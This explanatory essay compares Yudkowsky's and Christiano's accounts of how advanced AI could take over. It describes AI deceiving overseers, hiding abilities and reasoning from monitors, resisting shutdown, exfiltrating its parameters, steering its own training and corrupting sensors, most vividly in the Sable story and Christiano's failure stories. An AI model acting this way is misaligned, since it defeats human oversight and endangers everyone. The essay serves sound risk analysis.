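# Yudkowsky and Christiano on how advanced AI could take over

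## Yudkowsky, Christiano and what they agree on

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes, whether suddenly or gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two American researchers, have argued for years about how this might happen. Yudkowsky expects a system whose abilities suddenly spread far beyond anything its safety training covered. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy and scientific research first, while control passes to systems that pursue the wrong things. The two routes would give people different amounts of warning and different chances to learn from failures.

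Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. He also founded LessWrong, an online forum where much of this dispute has taken place. He was warning about superintelligence long before the present AI boom. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies* lists a pause on training runs and military strikes on rogue data centres among his proposals. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He has not softened since, and in September 2026 he, Soares and Sabien looked back on a year in which AI agents had broken out of OpenAI and hacked other companies (Yudkowsky, Soares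 and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*).

Christiano has worked closer to AI companies and government. He led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that he still heads. In 2024 the US Commerce Secretary made him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. He accepted, but wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

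### Training, alignment and the pull towards power

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very long list of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers don't set the parameters by hand. They choose a measure of how badly the network does, called the loss, and use a procedure called gradient descent to lower it. A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are. The training program uses calculus to find how a slight increase in each parameter would change the loss, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, the update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L(θ) for the list of slopes and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous number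 of examples. Later, in a stage called reinforcement learning, the developers set the model tasks, have a grader reward good attempts, and adjust the parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

An AI system is aligned if it has the goals its developers intended. Christiano often uses a narrower notion, intent alignment, which means only that the system tries to do what its operators want. An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes, because it may misjudge what its operators want or how to achieve it.

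Gradient descent selects for behaviour on the training examples, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour there. A model that learns to write software by passing tests might aim to write working software, to pass the tests by any means, or to do whatever keeps people using it. With any of these goals, it would score well. In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano made the general point that past some level of ability, a very wide range of motivations would lead a system to do well in training, because doing well preserves its influence over the world.

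The argument from instrumental convergence is that very different goals call for some of the same means, so many different mistaken goals could be harmful in similar ways. A system that wants to maximise a factory's output and one that wants to prove as many theorems as it can would both benefit from more money and computing power. Neither would achieve much of what it wants if people switched it off or rewrote its goals. If either system expected people to do that on discovering its aims, it would have a reason to hide them. An observer could therefore predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing what it ultimately wants.

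The argument applies only if a system plans towards outcomes, looks far enough ahead for extra power to be useful, and estimates that trying to gain power is worth the risk of getting caught. A program that answers one question and stops has little to gain. In *The Problem*, a statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) try to show that advanced AI would meet these conditions. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, is very likely to pursue goals, very likely to pursue the wrong ones, and lethally dangerous if it does. Christiano has a similar worry, based on how AI agents are trained. He wrote in September 2026 that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. He added that recent incidents suggest the possibility is more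 than theoretical.

### The exchange, 2018 to 2025

The main written record starts with Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), where he argued that AI would accelerate the whole economy before any one system could overpower everyone. In *What failure looks like* (2019) he described how people might lose control in such a world. In late 2021 the two men debated the pace of progress and the difficulty of alignment in a series of text chats. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives reasons to expect that the first dangerously capable AI will kill everyone. Christiano replied the same month with 19 points of agreement and a longer list of disagreements, most of which he said he stated without argument. In September 2025 Yudkowsky made his case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

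### What Christiano accepted in 2022

The 19 points are Christiano's statement of what he accepts, and Yudkowsky might word some of them differently. In the first, Christiano wrote that powerful AI systems have "a good chance" of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, which he thought much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technologies. He expected AI to end up far beyond human ability, with no strong technological hurdle near the human level. He thought there was very little chance that people would keep meaningful control of their future if very powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere.

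Christiano thought that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon, and that experts and governments would probably not agree on the danger until the annual risk was already substantial. Even agreement might not help much. In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence. A policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of cooperation between states that has often failed even when the stakes were clear.

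People usually make technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that this approach could fail for advanced AI, because companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment and so aren't forced to solve it in time. He also agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, meaning the first time anyone runs a system able to kill or disempower everyone. But he thought Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments, whereas he expected them to learn a great deal.

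Christiano also agreed with Yudkowsky on major technical points. He doubted that anyone could build a reward measure that would stay safe no matter how hard an arbitrarily smart system optimised it. He thought training would teach a system how the world works more reliably than it would instil a general habit of being nice. He also thought no existing alignment plan had a high probability of working without a lot of revision.

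Christiano wrote that a catastrophe may well look like an abrupt "coup", with little chance to resist, and he complained that people keep replacing this with duller stories. Armed robots under AI control might hasten a coup, but he thought the step from AI that only does research to AI that controls everything, including robots, would take less than a year. He thought the change from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisably transformed world would more likely take years than decades, with "a real chance that it's months".

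This is hard to reconcile with the common picture of Christiano as someone who expects a mild or slow outcome. That picture comes partly from his term "slow" takeoff, which is a claim about economic growth and describes something very fast by any ordinary standard. It also comes partly from his 2019 essay. According to a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, the wording of the essay's original draft led journalists to conclude that he thought a sudden or violent takeover fairly unlikely. His recent statements are harder to misread in this way. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported a November 2026 lecture in Toronto in which Christiano described an AI that recruits human allies and plays people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government tried to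 shut it down, he said, the public might be unable to tell an AI problem from an abuse of power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, judged Christiano's account remarkably close, apart from the timing, to the one he might have given in 2016.

### Their probabilities

Christiano has estimated the probability of several different events. His 2023 post *My views on "doom"* gave a set of linked estimates, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces and charts. He gave new estimates in his September 2026 board statement, and again that November in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) and in lectures that *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length. The best-known figure for Yudkowsky comes from a 2025 New York Times profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, in which the reporter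 recalled what Yudkowsky said when they first met.

| Who and when | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die within 10 years of the building of powerful AI | 20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same 10 years | 46% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | 4% over one year, 15% over three |
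| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover within three years, if development goes as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Yudkowsky, reported September 2025 | AI kills the reporter, no date given | 99.5% |

Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI able to make human labour obsolete. The 46% combines 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15 for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. Takeovers that kill most people account for 11 of the 20 points in the second row. That is half of the 22 points for takeover, so in 2023 he expected about half of all takeovers to kill most people. In the later Toronto lectures, he again defined takeover separately from death. It meant that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots",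 and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after it.

His one-year figure seems to have more than doubled between September and November 2026, from 4% to about 10%. That may overstate the change, since 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio, and he had warned in September that his numbers did not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates. He did have new evidence by November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. The 15% figure is lower than the coin flip over three years because it allows for the chance that someone slows development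 down, whereas the coin flip assumes that nobody does.

Comparing 99.5% with 10% would be misleading for similar reasons. Yudkowsky's figure is for death, with no deadline, while Christiano's is for loss of control within a year. Yudkowsky's also comes from a journalist's memory of an offhand remark. Soares told Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, that humanity more likely than not has less than 10 years left, but that is his own estimate, not Yudkowsky's.

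The book's central claim is also conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone will die if anyone anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. They give no odds that anyone will build it, and *The Problem* says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. Christiano's one-year estimate of takeover risk, by contrast, already includes the chance that superintelligence does not arrive within the year. He told Patel that there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and a takeover risk "significantly more" than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. Assuming nearly all of that risk comes from superintelligence, dividing it by one-third gives a takeover risk above 30% if superintelligence arrives within the year.

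A conditional in Christiano's September statement is even closer to the book's. He wrote that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, after which "most people could die". He and Yudkowsky therefore have similar expectations about losing control of superintelligence built with today's methods. They disagree about whether everyone would then die and whether better methods will arrive first. Christiano is only modestly hopeful about better methods. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems will themselves find a solution while their abilities are growing explosively.

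## How Yudkowsky expects a takeover to happen

Yudkowsky thinks life could look fairly normal until the day an AI system kills everyone. In a text chat about the pace of AI (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody fell over dead in three seconds. He doesn't claim to know exactly how a takeover would happen. In the chat he sketched one route as an example of what he couldn't rule out, and he complained that people treat such sketches as the foundation of his whole view. Still, the chat, his 2022 list and his 2025 book all describe broadly similar stages.

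### From prototype to attack

Yudkowsky expects the dangerous system to be a research prototype, because products on the market lag well behind the systems that laboratories have working. He told Christiano that the company that ends the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved it. In his sketch, the researchers use one AI to help build the next, get excited by the results and give the project ten times as much computing power. The result is a "deeply general" system that can work out unfamiliar problems, whereas earlier systems relied on shallow patterns in their training data.

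The AI's abilities then spread to subjects that nobody trained it on, which researchers call capability generalisation. Yudkowsky compares this to the human brain, which evolved for tasks like chipping hand axes but can also design nuclear plants. A system that can learn about anything would also work out that it is a program, that people are running it, and that they would stop or change it if they disliked its aims.

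From then on, people could learn little by watching it. In MIRI's 2022 list, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that a system with this awareness can choose its outputs to mislead people, even about how intelligent it is. Meanwhile, it looks for ways to manage without its makers. In the 2021 sketch, it puts a hidden copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, steals computing power for the copy and runs experiments until the copy is superintelligent. Yudkowsky expects such a system to gain physical power by using commercial services and unwitting human helpers to build its own technology, so that it no longer needs human industry. He expects it to then attack once, before people know they are in a fight.

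The step from intelligence to physical power is one of the weaker parts of Yudkowsky's argument. Kraus, who reviewed the 2025 book for Lawfare, argued that nobody knows how fast even a superintelligence could do the science it would need, and that a system only moderately smarter than people might struggle to do it. Such a system might also face billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to stop it. Yudkowsky expects those agents to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

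### Why abilities might outrun alignment

A powerful system would be no threat if its goals were still the ones its developers intended. Yudkowsky's central claim in *AGI Ruin* is that once a system's capabilities start to generalise far, they generalise further than its alignment does.

Part of Yudkowsky's case is that training corrects false beliefs much better than it corrects wrong goals. Suppose developers train a system to run a hospital and reward it when the records show that patients have recovered. The system might end up with the goal of helping patients recover, or with the goal of making the records look good. As long as the staff keep honest records, either goal leads it to treat patients well and earns the same reward, so gradient descent doesn't favor one over the other. A false belief about infection would mean fewer recoveries and less reward under either goal, so training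 would correct it. Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" at a wrong prediction, but not at a goal that happens to fit all the training cases. If the system later becomes able to write the records itself, its medical knowledge will still be accurate, but if its goal is good records, it can falsify them and will no longer have a reason to treat patients.

Yudkowsky also thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that alignment has nothing comparable. Chemistry, business and war draw on much the same skills: forming accurate beliefs, tracing causes and planning several steps ahead. Training on many different tasks should therefore keep pushing a system towards those skills, and once it has them, they will work on tasks it has never seen. Soares compares this to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. On this view, a system's intelligence does not determine its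 aims, and no similarly strong pull draws those aims towards what people want.

The point about beliefs and goals holds wherever the training examples are consistent with two different goals. Christiano included something close to it among his points of agreement in 2022. How much it matters depends on which examples developers can supply. They could deliberately falsify some hospital records and reward the system for treating the patients anyway. Yudkowsky replies that nobody can safely supply the most important example, a real opportunity to overpower humanity, and that human graders make systematic errors, which a system will also learn. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects to the assumption that developers would train a system while it is weak and then trust it once it is strong. He sees nothing in foreseeable methods that requires such a leap, because developers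 can keep training the system as its intelligence gradually increases. That would narrow each gap between training and use, but it still wouldn't test how the system behaves when it has a real opportunity to overpower humanity.

The claim about a simple core is less well supported. Yudkowsky's main evidence is a single case, the rise of humans, and he acknowledged in a 2021 chat that systems built from shallower patterns might get a long way first. Christiano told him in the same chat that models in which the first system to find the "real core of generality" ends the world were "bonkers", and offered to bet against them.

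### Safeguards that fail together

A distribution shift occurs when a system meets situations unlike those it trained on. Yudkowsky thinks that becoming much more intelligent is itself a drastic shift, because it gives a system new options and new ways of thinking. A fast gain in intelligence could therefore break many safeguards at about the same time. Suppose a developer relies on a model not noticing when it is being tested, and on a monitor that reads its reasoning. If the model became much more capable, it might learn to recognise the tests and to reason in ways the monitor can't follow, all within one training run.

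Yudkowsky roughly estimates how many problems of superintelligence might appear late. One such problem is that a system may deliberately act more aligned than it is. If this problem appears about midway through the sequence, about half of the others will first appear after it, when developers can no longer take good behaviour at face value. Christiano answered that researchers can study this pretence in advance. Failing to solve it would already be fatal, so the later problems matter mainly if researchers succeed, and then they can see and study those problems too. His answer works if there is time between one problem and the next. A fast enough gain in capability would bring them all at once, so the disagreement comes back to how fast AI improves.

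Some safeguards might also conflict directly with a system's goals. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility conflicts with almost any goal, since a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off. Giving the robot credit for being switched off doesn't easily solve this. If it still expects more value from running, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, and if it expects more from being switched off, it has a reason to get them to press it. If the two values are exactly equal, it has neither reason, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. MIRI looked for a formula that would make an agent accept being switched off without seeking it, and failed to find one.

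Yudkowsky compares training a general reasoner to be corrigible with teaching a system that understands arithmetic to make an exception and answer 555 for 222 + 222. The exception might hold on familiar problems but would probably break on new ones. Christiano thinks MIRI's failure is weak evidence about whether corrigibility is possible, because society has spent very little effort on the problem. The calculation also describes an agent that ranks every outcome on one scale, and a trained network may have corrigible habits without such a ranking.

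Critics also doubt that training will produce an agent with strong goals. The newsletter Changing Lanes' *Book Review* complains that the 2025 book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. A repost of the review added a finding from the AI company Anthropic that might count against this complaint. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave favourable grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when told that a favourable grade would. The models were weighing consequences as well as grading, which is a weak form of wanting something, though far short of pursuing a secret plan for months.

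### The sharp left turn

Soares combined these arguments in a 2022 essay about what he called a "sharp left turn", the moment when a system's capabilities start to work far outside its training but its alignment doesn't. He illustrates it with an invented company, OpenMind, whose researchers conclude from their systems' behavior that alignment is easy. The systems pursue objectives described in plain English, avoid strip-mining the world of Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as any others. They also let certain characters remove them from video games, which the researchers take as a sign that they will accept being switched off.

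Then one system takes the turn. OpenMind had trained its systems not to assume that bad situations are unlikely, and this lesson carries over well because accurate beliefs help with any goal. The training to accept shutdown fails because survival also helps with almost any goal. Soares stresses that the system needn't rewrite its own code for this to happen. He notes that humans surpassed every other animal without redesigning their brains.

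The OpenMind example also shows why the idea is hard to test. Soares expects systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, so he doesn't count good results as much evidence against it. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient. He could change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a turn, but he couldn't say which thresholds and only hoped to recognise them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make the related objection that the 2025 book relies on parables and vague theory where a reader would expect evidence. The sharp left turn could still be real, but the difficulty of testing it makes near-certainty hard to justify.

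### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters of their 2025 book to a fictional takeover. A company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, a model with a humanlike long-term memory that performs better the more machines it runs on. Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers and uses English only to talk to people. Galvanic runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 specialised chips and sets it hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, then unproven. During the run, Sable produces more than a trillion of these lists. If each were equivalent to one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all, according to passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion note to a video version of the story.

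Sable uses some 13,000 lines of thought for the mathematics and the rest to gain knowledge and improve its own thinking. Within an hour it is thinking in a new internal language. Galvanic had used half a dozen techniques to train its models not to escape. All of them had worked on earlier models, but the one that should now raise an alarm fails to detect the new kind of thought. Sable concludes that it could achieve more if it were free.

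Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on the night's work, so while solving problems it repeats certain thoughts to get gradient descent to strengthen them in later versions of itself. It proves a few modest theorems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would attract too much attention. In the morning the engineers are pleased with the results and train on them. Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.

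The copies running on customers' networks begin to coordinate. They steal Sable's parameters from Galvanic, obtain 2,000 chips and run one copy that nobody monitors. Sable wants to make itself smarter but has its own alignment problem, since further training might change its goals. Instead, it breaks into Galvanic and replaces the parameters of a smaller model that the company is about to release to the public. Over the next five months, it earns and steals money, befriends lonely people, influences lobbyists and sabotages rival AI projects.

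Sable still cannot reach some military laboratories, and it worries about what they might build. It causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on it for treatment, and robots take over the work of those who die. Three years after that first night, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without losing its goals. It becomes a superintelligence, and humanity dies, either because Sable kills everyone on purpose or because its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable.

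Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending of this story as a forecast. Sable's design, Galvanic's safeguards, the timing and each of the tricks are illustrations. They compare forecasting a takeover to forecasting a game against Stockfish, a chess program that beats any human, where anyone can predict the winner but nobody can predict the program's moves. The book's online supplement adds, in *Resources for Part II*, that any particular path becomes unlikely after a few choices, even if each is plausible. Another page, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, says that Yudkowsky and Soares chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" version. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself, and gone straight from the first night to superintelligence.

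The slow version chosen for the book is quite different from the single strike that Yudkowsky described in 2021. Mowshowitz, who agrees with most of the book, notes in his *Book Review* (2025) that the explosive growth in intelligence comes well after people have lost control. He picks out three hard steps. Sable's copies have to work together for a common purpose, Sable has to open up a substantial lead over other AI systems, and nobody can discover the escaped AI in a way that leads to a coordinated response. He also reports an objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought the story relied too heavily on Sable's ability to think across so many machines. The video version keeps the plot but turns Sable into many separate copies of a scaled-up language model that reasons in words, which suggests that the story needn't rely so heavily on that ability.

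Kraus finds the third step the least believable. In the story, nobody meaningfully regulates AI, hundreds of companies adopt Sable without question, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. The pandemic lasts for years without anyone suspecting an autonomous AI. Kraus thinks this would be unrealistic even in 2025, and more so in a world whose AI had reached Sable's level. Mowshowitz grants that many people would probably suspect the truth, but doubts it would help much. He points to leaded petrol, which stayed on sale long after clear warnings. That example shows that people can ignore a slow harm they don't fully understand, but it is weaker support for the idea that governments would ignore an opponent breaking into their networks.

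### Why a system might wait, then act

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky argued that steady progress in AI could lead to a sudden attack. He was answering Christiano's view that a slightly weaker AI would come before any extremely powerful one. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the weaker AI might come only two hours earlier. He argued that an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions won't start anything, to avoid being caught, but one that is very sure it can hide everything will attack.

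The reasoning can be modeled as a choice between acting now and waiting. If a successful takeover is worth 1 and getting caught is worth 0, an attempt that would succeed with probability *p* has an expected value of *p*. Waiting has a value *w*, which may be high because the system can try later with better odds. The system acts only when *p* is greater than *w*. If *w* is 0.97, the system does nothing and looks obedient while *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.96, then attacks when *p* reaches 0.98, even though its ability has barely changed.

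On this account, past good behaviour is poor evidence about a system that understands its position. Yudkowsky also doubted that people would read the earlier signs correctly. He expected a system that half understood its situation to avoid actions its operators would object to, and he expected the operators to be delighted with it. If they became alarmed and stopped, he expected somebody else to continue.

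In this calculation, waiting is valuable only to a system that expects to last and to keep its goals. A system that expects its developers to retrain or replace it next month might put *w* at 0.05 and attempt a takeover despite a poor chance of success. Others might overestimate *p*. Yudkowsky's list partly covers this, since it describes a system that sees little to gain from waiting another month. But many impatient or mistaken systems could come before a patient and accurate one, and their failed attempts would be warning shots, which do harm but leave people able to respond. The argument shows that a sudden attack can follow smooth progress, but not that nothing alarming would happen first.

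### Christiano's reply

Christiano thinks training works against systems that hide their abilities. Developers constantly reward models for impressive work, so gradient descent will "aggressively" favour models that show what they can do. He argued in 2022 that by the time any system could develop the technology for Yudkowsky's attack, people would already have seen systems do something only slightly less impressive.

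This is strong against a system that hides most of its skill throughout training. Whenever such a system slipped and did better work, it would earn a higher score, and training would make the slip more common. It is weaker against a system that has already done well and holds back only its best work, as Sable does with the Riemann hypothesis, because training can reinforce a proof only if the system sometimes writes one. The pressure also applies only to skills that developers measure, so it would not expose a system that does its best on every task and hides only its goals.

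His other reply is that weaker systems would come first. By the time an extraordinarily powerful AI existed, they would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have transformed human research. Yudkowsky's stories, he wrote, describe what would happen if someone magically handed people an extraordinarily powerful AI that they had failed to align. He had made the same point in 2021, arguing that if a system could go from modest to overwhelming power in a day, then years before, an earlier one could have done it in a month. He asked Yudkowsky for a precedent for a "weird powerful prototype" that went straight from doing nothing to having a large effect.

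Yudkowsky thought it common for a predecessor with nearly all of an invention's technology to have almost none of its effect. His examples included the first aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor. An almost-critical reactor, for instance, produces almost nothing. He also asked where anyone could find an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and was now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. Christiano answered that leading AI projects have already made the easy gains, so a single new idea is unlikely to put one of them far ahead.

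If Christiano is right, an AI that might attempt a takeover would emerge into a world with advanced defences and a better understanding of AI, or into one that a weaker system has already ruined. The first possibility makes Yudkowsky's scenario less likely, but in the second, AI has still caused a catastrophe. Christiano allows that a catastrophe may well look like an abrupt coup, so he mainly objects to the idea that it would come from one system in an otherwise ordinary world.

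### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

In her review *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier thinks the book's whole case depends on AI going rapidly from below human ability to far above it. She writes that the book's story and its chapters on why present safety plans would fail both assume this, yet the book gives the idea two sentences in the introduction and hardly defends it. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a fast rise.

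He has a point about the attack. *Why did you pick this setup?*, in the book's supplement, outlines a different story with no breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy, people patch its faults as they find them, and it is "mostly fine" until an ordinary day when the world's AI systems could, for the first time, push humans aside if they acted together. This story applies the concealment argument to many systems instead of one. It requires a threshold past which the systems could succeed in taking over, but no jump in their ability.

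The claim that failure is nearly certain is harder to defend without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Kraus says Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to be lethal. They do give one reason in a passage quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is that the AI that matters sees a realistic option of killing everyone, unlike an AI that people can test safely. That difference would exist however slowly AI improved. It is a serious problem because nobody can fully test safety methods in advance, but methods that had worked through a long series of smaller steps might still work on the AI that matters. Collier made a similar distinction in a comment reproduced in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review. She would agree that there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone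 dying, but the book tries to show that no current plan can work at all.

Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked with both authors, identifies the gap more precisely in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques in today's world. But someone may build it decades from now, after people have lived with powerful AI for years and researchers have seen their systems do many unintended and harmful things. The authors are confident that these differences wouldn't change the outcome, but they barely explain why in the book. Shlegeris thinks the years before superintelligence offer many chances to reduce the risk. He also thinks the danger could come sooner than the book suggests, because people might hand over control, deliberately or not, to systems much less powerful than the ones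 it describes.

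## How Christiano expects control to be lost

Christiano expects people to hand over much of their control voluntarily, before any AI system could take it by force. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he describes a world in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. People who work in these fields rely on AI to tell them what is going on. Few of them understand the details, so the job of catching bad behaviour falls mostly to other AI systems. He thinks that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. He says they could do so even in his optimistic futures, in which they don't want to.

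His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* gives two reasons why such systems might act against people. Part I covers systems that pursue proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want, and Part II covers systems that seek influence for themselves. Both parts assume that nobody has solved intent alignment, and Christiano expected the two problems to interact.

### Getting what people can measure

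Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. In Christiano's example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which work. A friend who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice has no such measure. The effects of the vote may take decades to appear, and even Bob's later satisfaction is a poor test, because a skilled persuader could produce that too. So the friend has to understand the issues and why a piece of advice would help.

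Machine learning can search through a huge number of strategies for any that raise a score, so Christiano thinks it will be much more useful for persuading people than for helping them work out what is true. He also expects it to be more useful for increasing people's wealth on paper than for increasing their real control over resources, and more useful for reducing reported crime than for preventing crime.

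Christiano only outlines the case of law enforcement, but the details are easy to fill in. Suppose a city trains an AI system to reduce the number of crimes that people report. At first, the system learns where burglaries cluster and sends patrols there, so both crime and reports fall. But the count also falls when victims don't bother to report burglaries. The more strategies the system can try, the more likely it is to find some that reduce reports without preventing crime. It might start by lengthening the form for reporting a theft. Christiano expects such systems eventually to create a false sense of security, hide police failures, suppress complaints and coerce citizens.

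For a while the city can repair the proxy. It shortens the form, bans the tricks it knows about and pays for an anonymous survey of victims. These repairs make the score a better guide to crime, but a system that can predict who will answer the survey can concentrate on reassuring those people. When the tricks become too subtle for people to find unaided, the city trains a second AI system to look for them. The city then has to score that system too, perhaps by how few scandals come to light, so it is relying on a proxy again. Christiano expects that any large attempt at reform will eventually meet resistance from millions of systems pursuing simple goals of their own.

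People may never agree that things have gone wrong. Reported crime would be low, people would say they felt safe, and for a while many of them really would be getting richer. Christiano expects well-informed people to disagree honestly about whether this is good, since the forces taking control from humans would look much like corporate lobbying. He expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they will mostly be badly directed. A country that slowed down would fall behind in wealth and military power. Investors would still own companies and legislators would still pass laws, but their choices would have less and less effect.

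All this depends on human understanding falling behind and staying behind. One commenter on the essay thought people might avoid the problem by default, because they could also use AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented, doubted that a partial loss of control would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align later systems better and to undo the manipulation, while people who couldn't do that would soon lose nearly all control. In his replies, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

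### Better checks and the problem they leave

In an interview with Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared poorly aligned AI systems to employees who care only about their performance reviews. Such an employee can still do excellent work. If he fakes a week's figures, his employer may find out the following week and start to penalise any work that comes to look suspicious within a month of being done. An employee who foresees this will stop faking. The employer can later extend that period to one year or five.

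Longer reviews would deal with every kind of fraud the employer has ever seen, but the employee would still care only about the review. The remaining danger is a fraud that the employer can never discover or punish. A single employee could hardly commit such a fraud, but Christiano asks listeners to imagine ten such employees for every human, including those who would investigate the fraud and those who serve in the army.

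Christiano doesn't think it would be obviously foolish to rely on longer reviews. They would have a long record of success, and the remaining risk would be of a kind nobody had seen. Anyone who worried about it would struggle to say what people should do instead. A company that stopped using the systems would expect a less careful rival to carry on.

Christiano applied this pattern to a whole economy in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). AI systems design factories, invest money and help the US defence department choose its drones. Events move so quickly that people can no longer judge a factory design or a battle plan by looking at it, so they judge by results, which are sometimes misleading. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city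 after working out how to corrupt the communications so that everything seems fine. People fix these faults by penalising fraud that comes to light later, correcting the audits and adding satellites and other sensors.

The fixes work. When untraceable drones threaten to rob and kidnap people, new rules make someone liable for any damage a drone does, and the cities are safe. But AI systems maintain the surveillance behind these rules, and people know only that it seems to work. People could still shut everything down, but the United States would become militarily irrelevant unless China did the same. Most people are healthier and happier than before. Some AI watchdogs look for hidden dangers, but they can always produce a frightening story. People can't tell which stories are true, and eventually stop reacting.

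By now the AI systems are extremely good at making sure nobody reports a problem, and they find a way to guarantee this permanently. They break into sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

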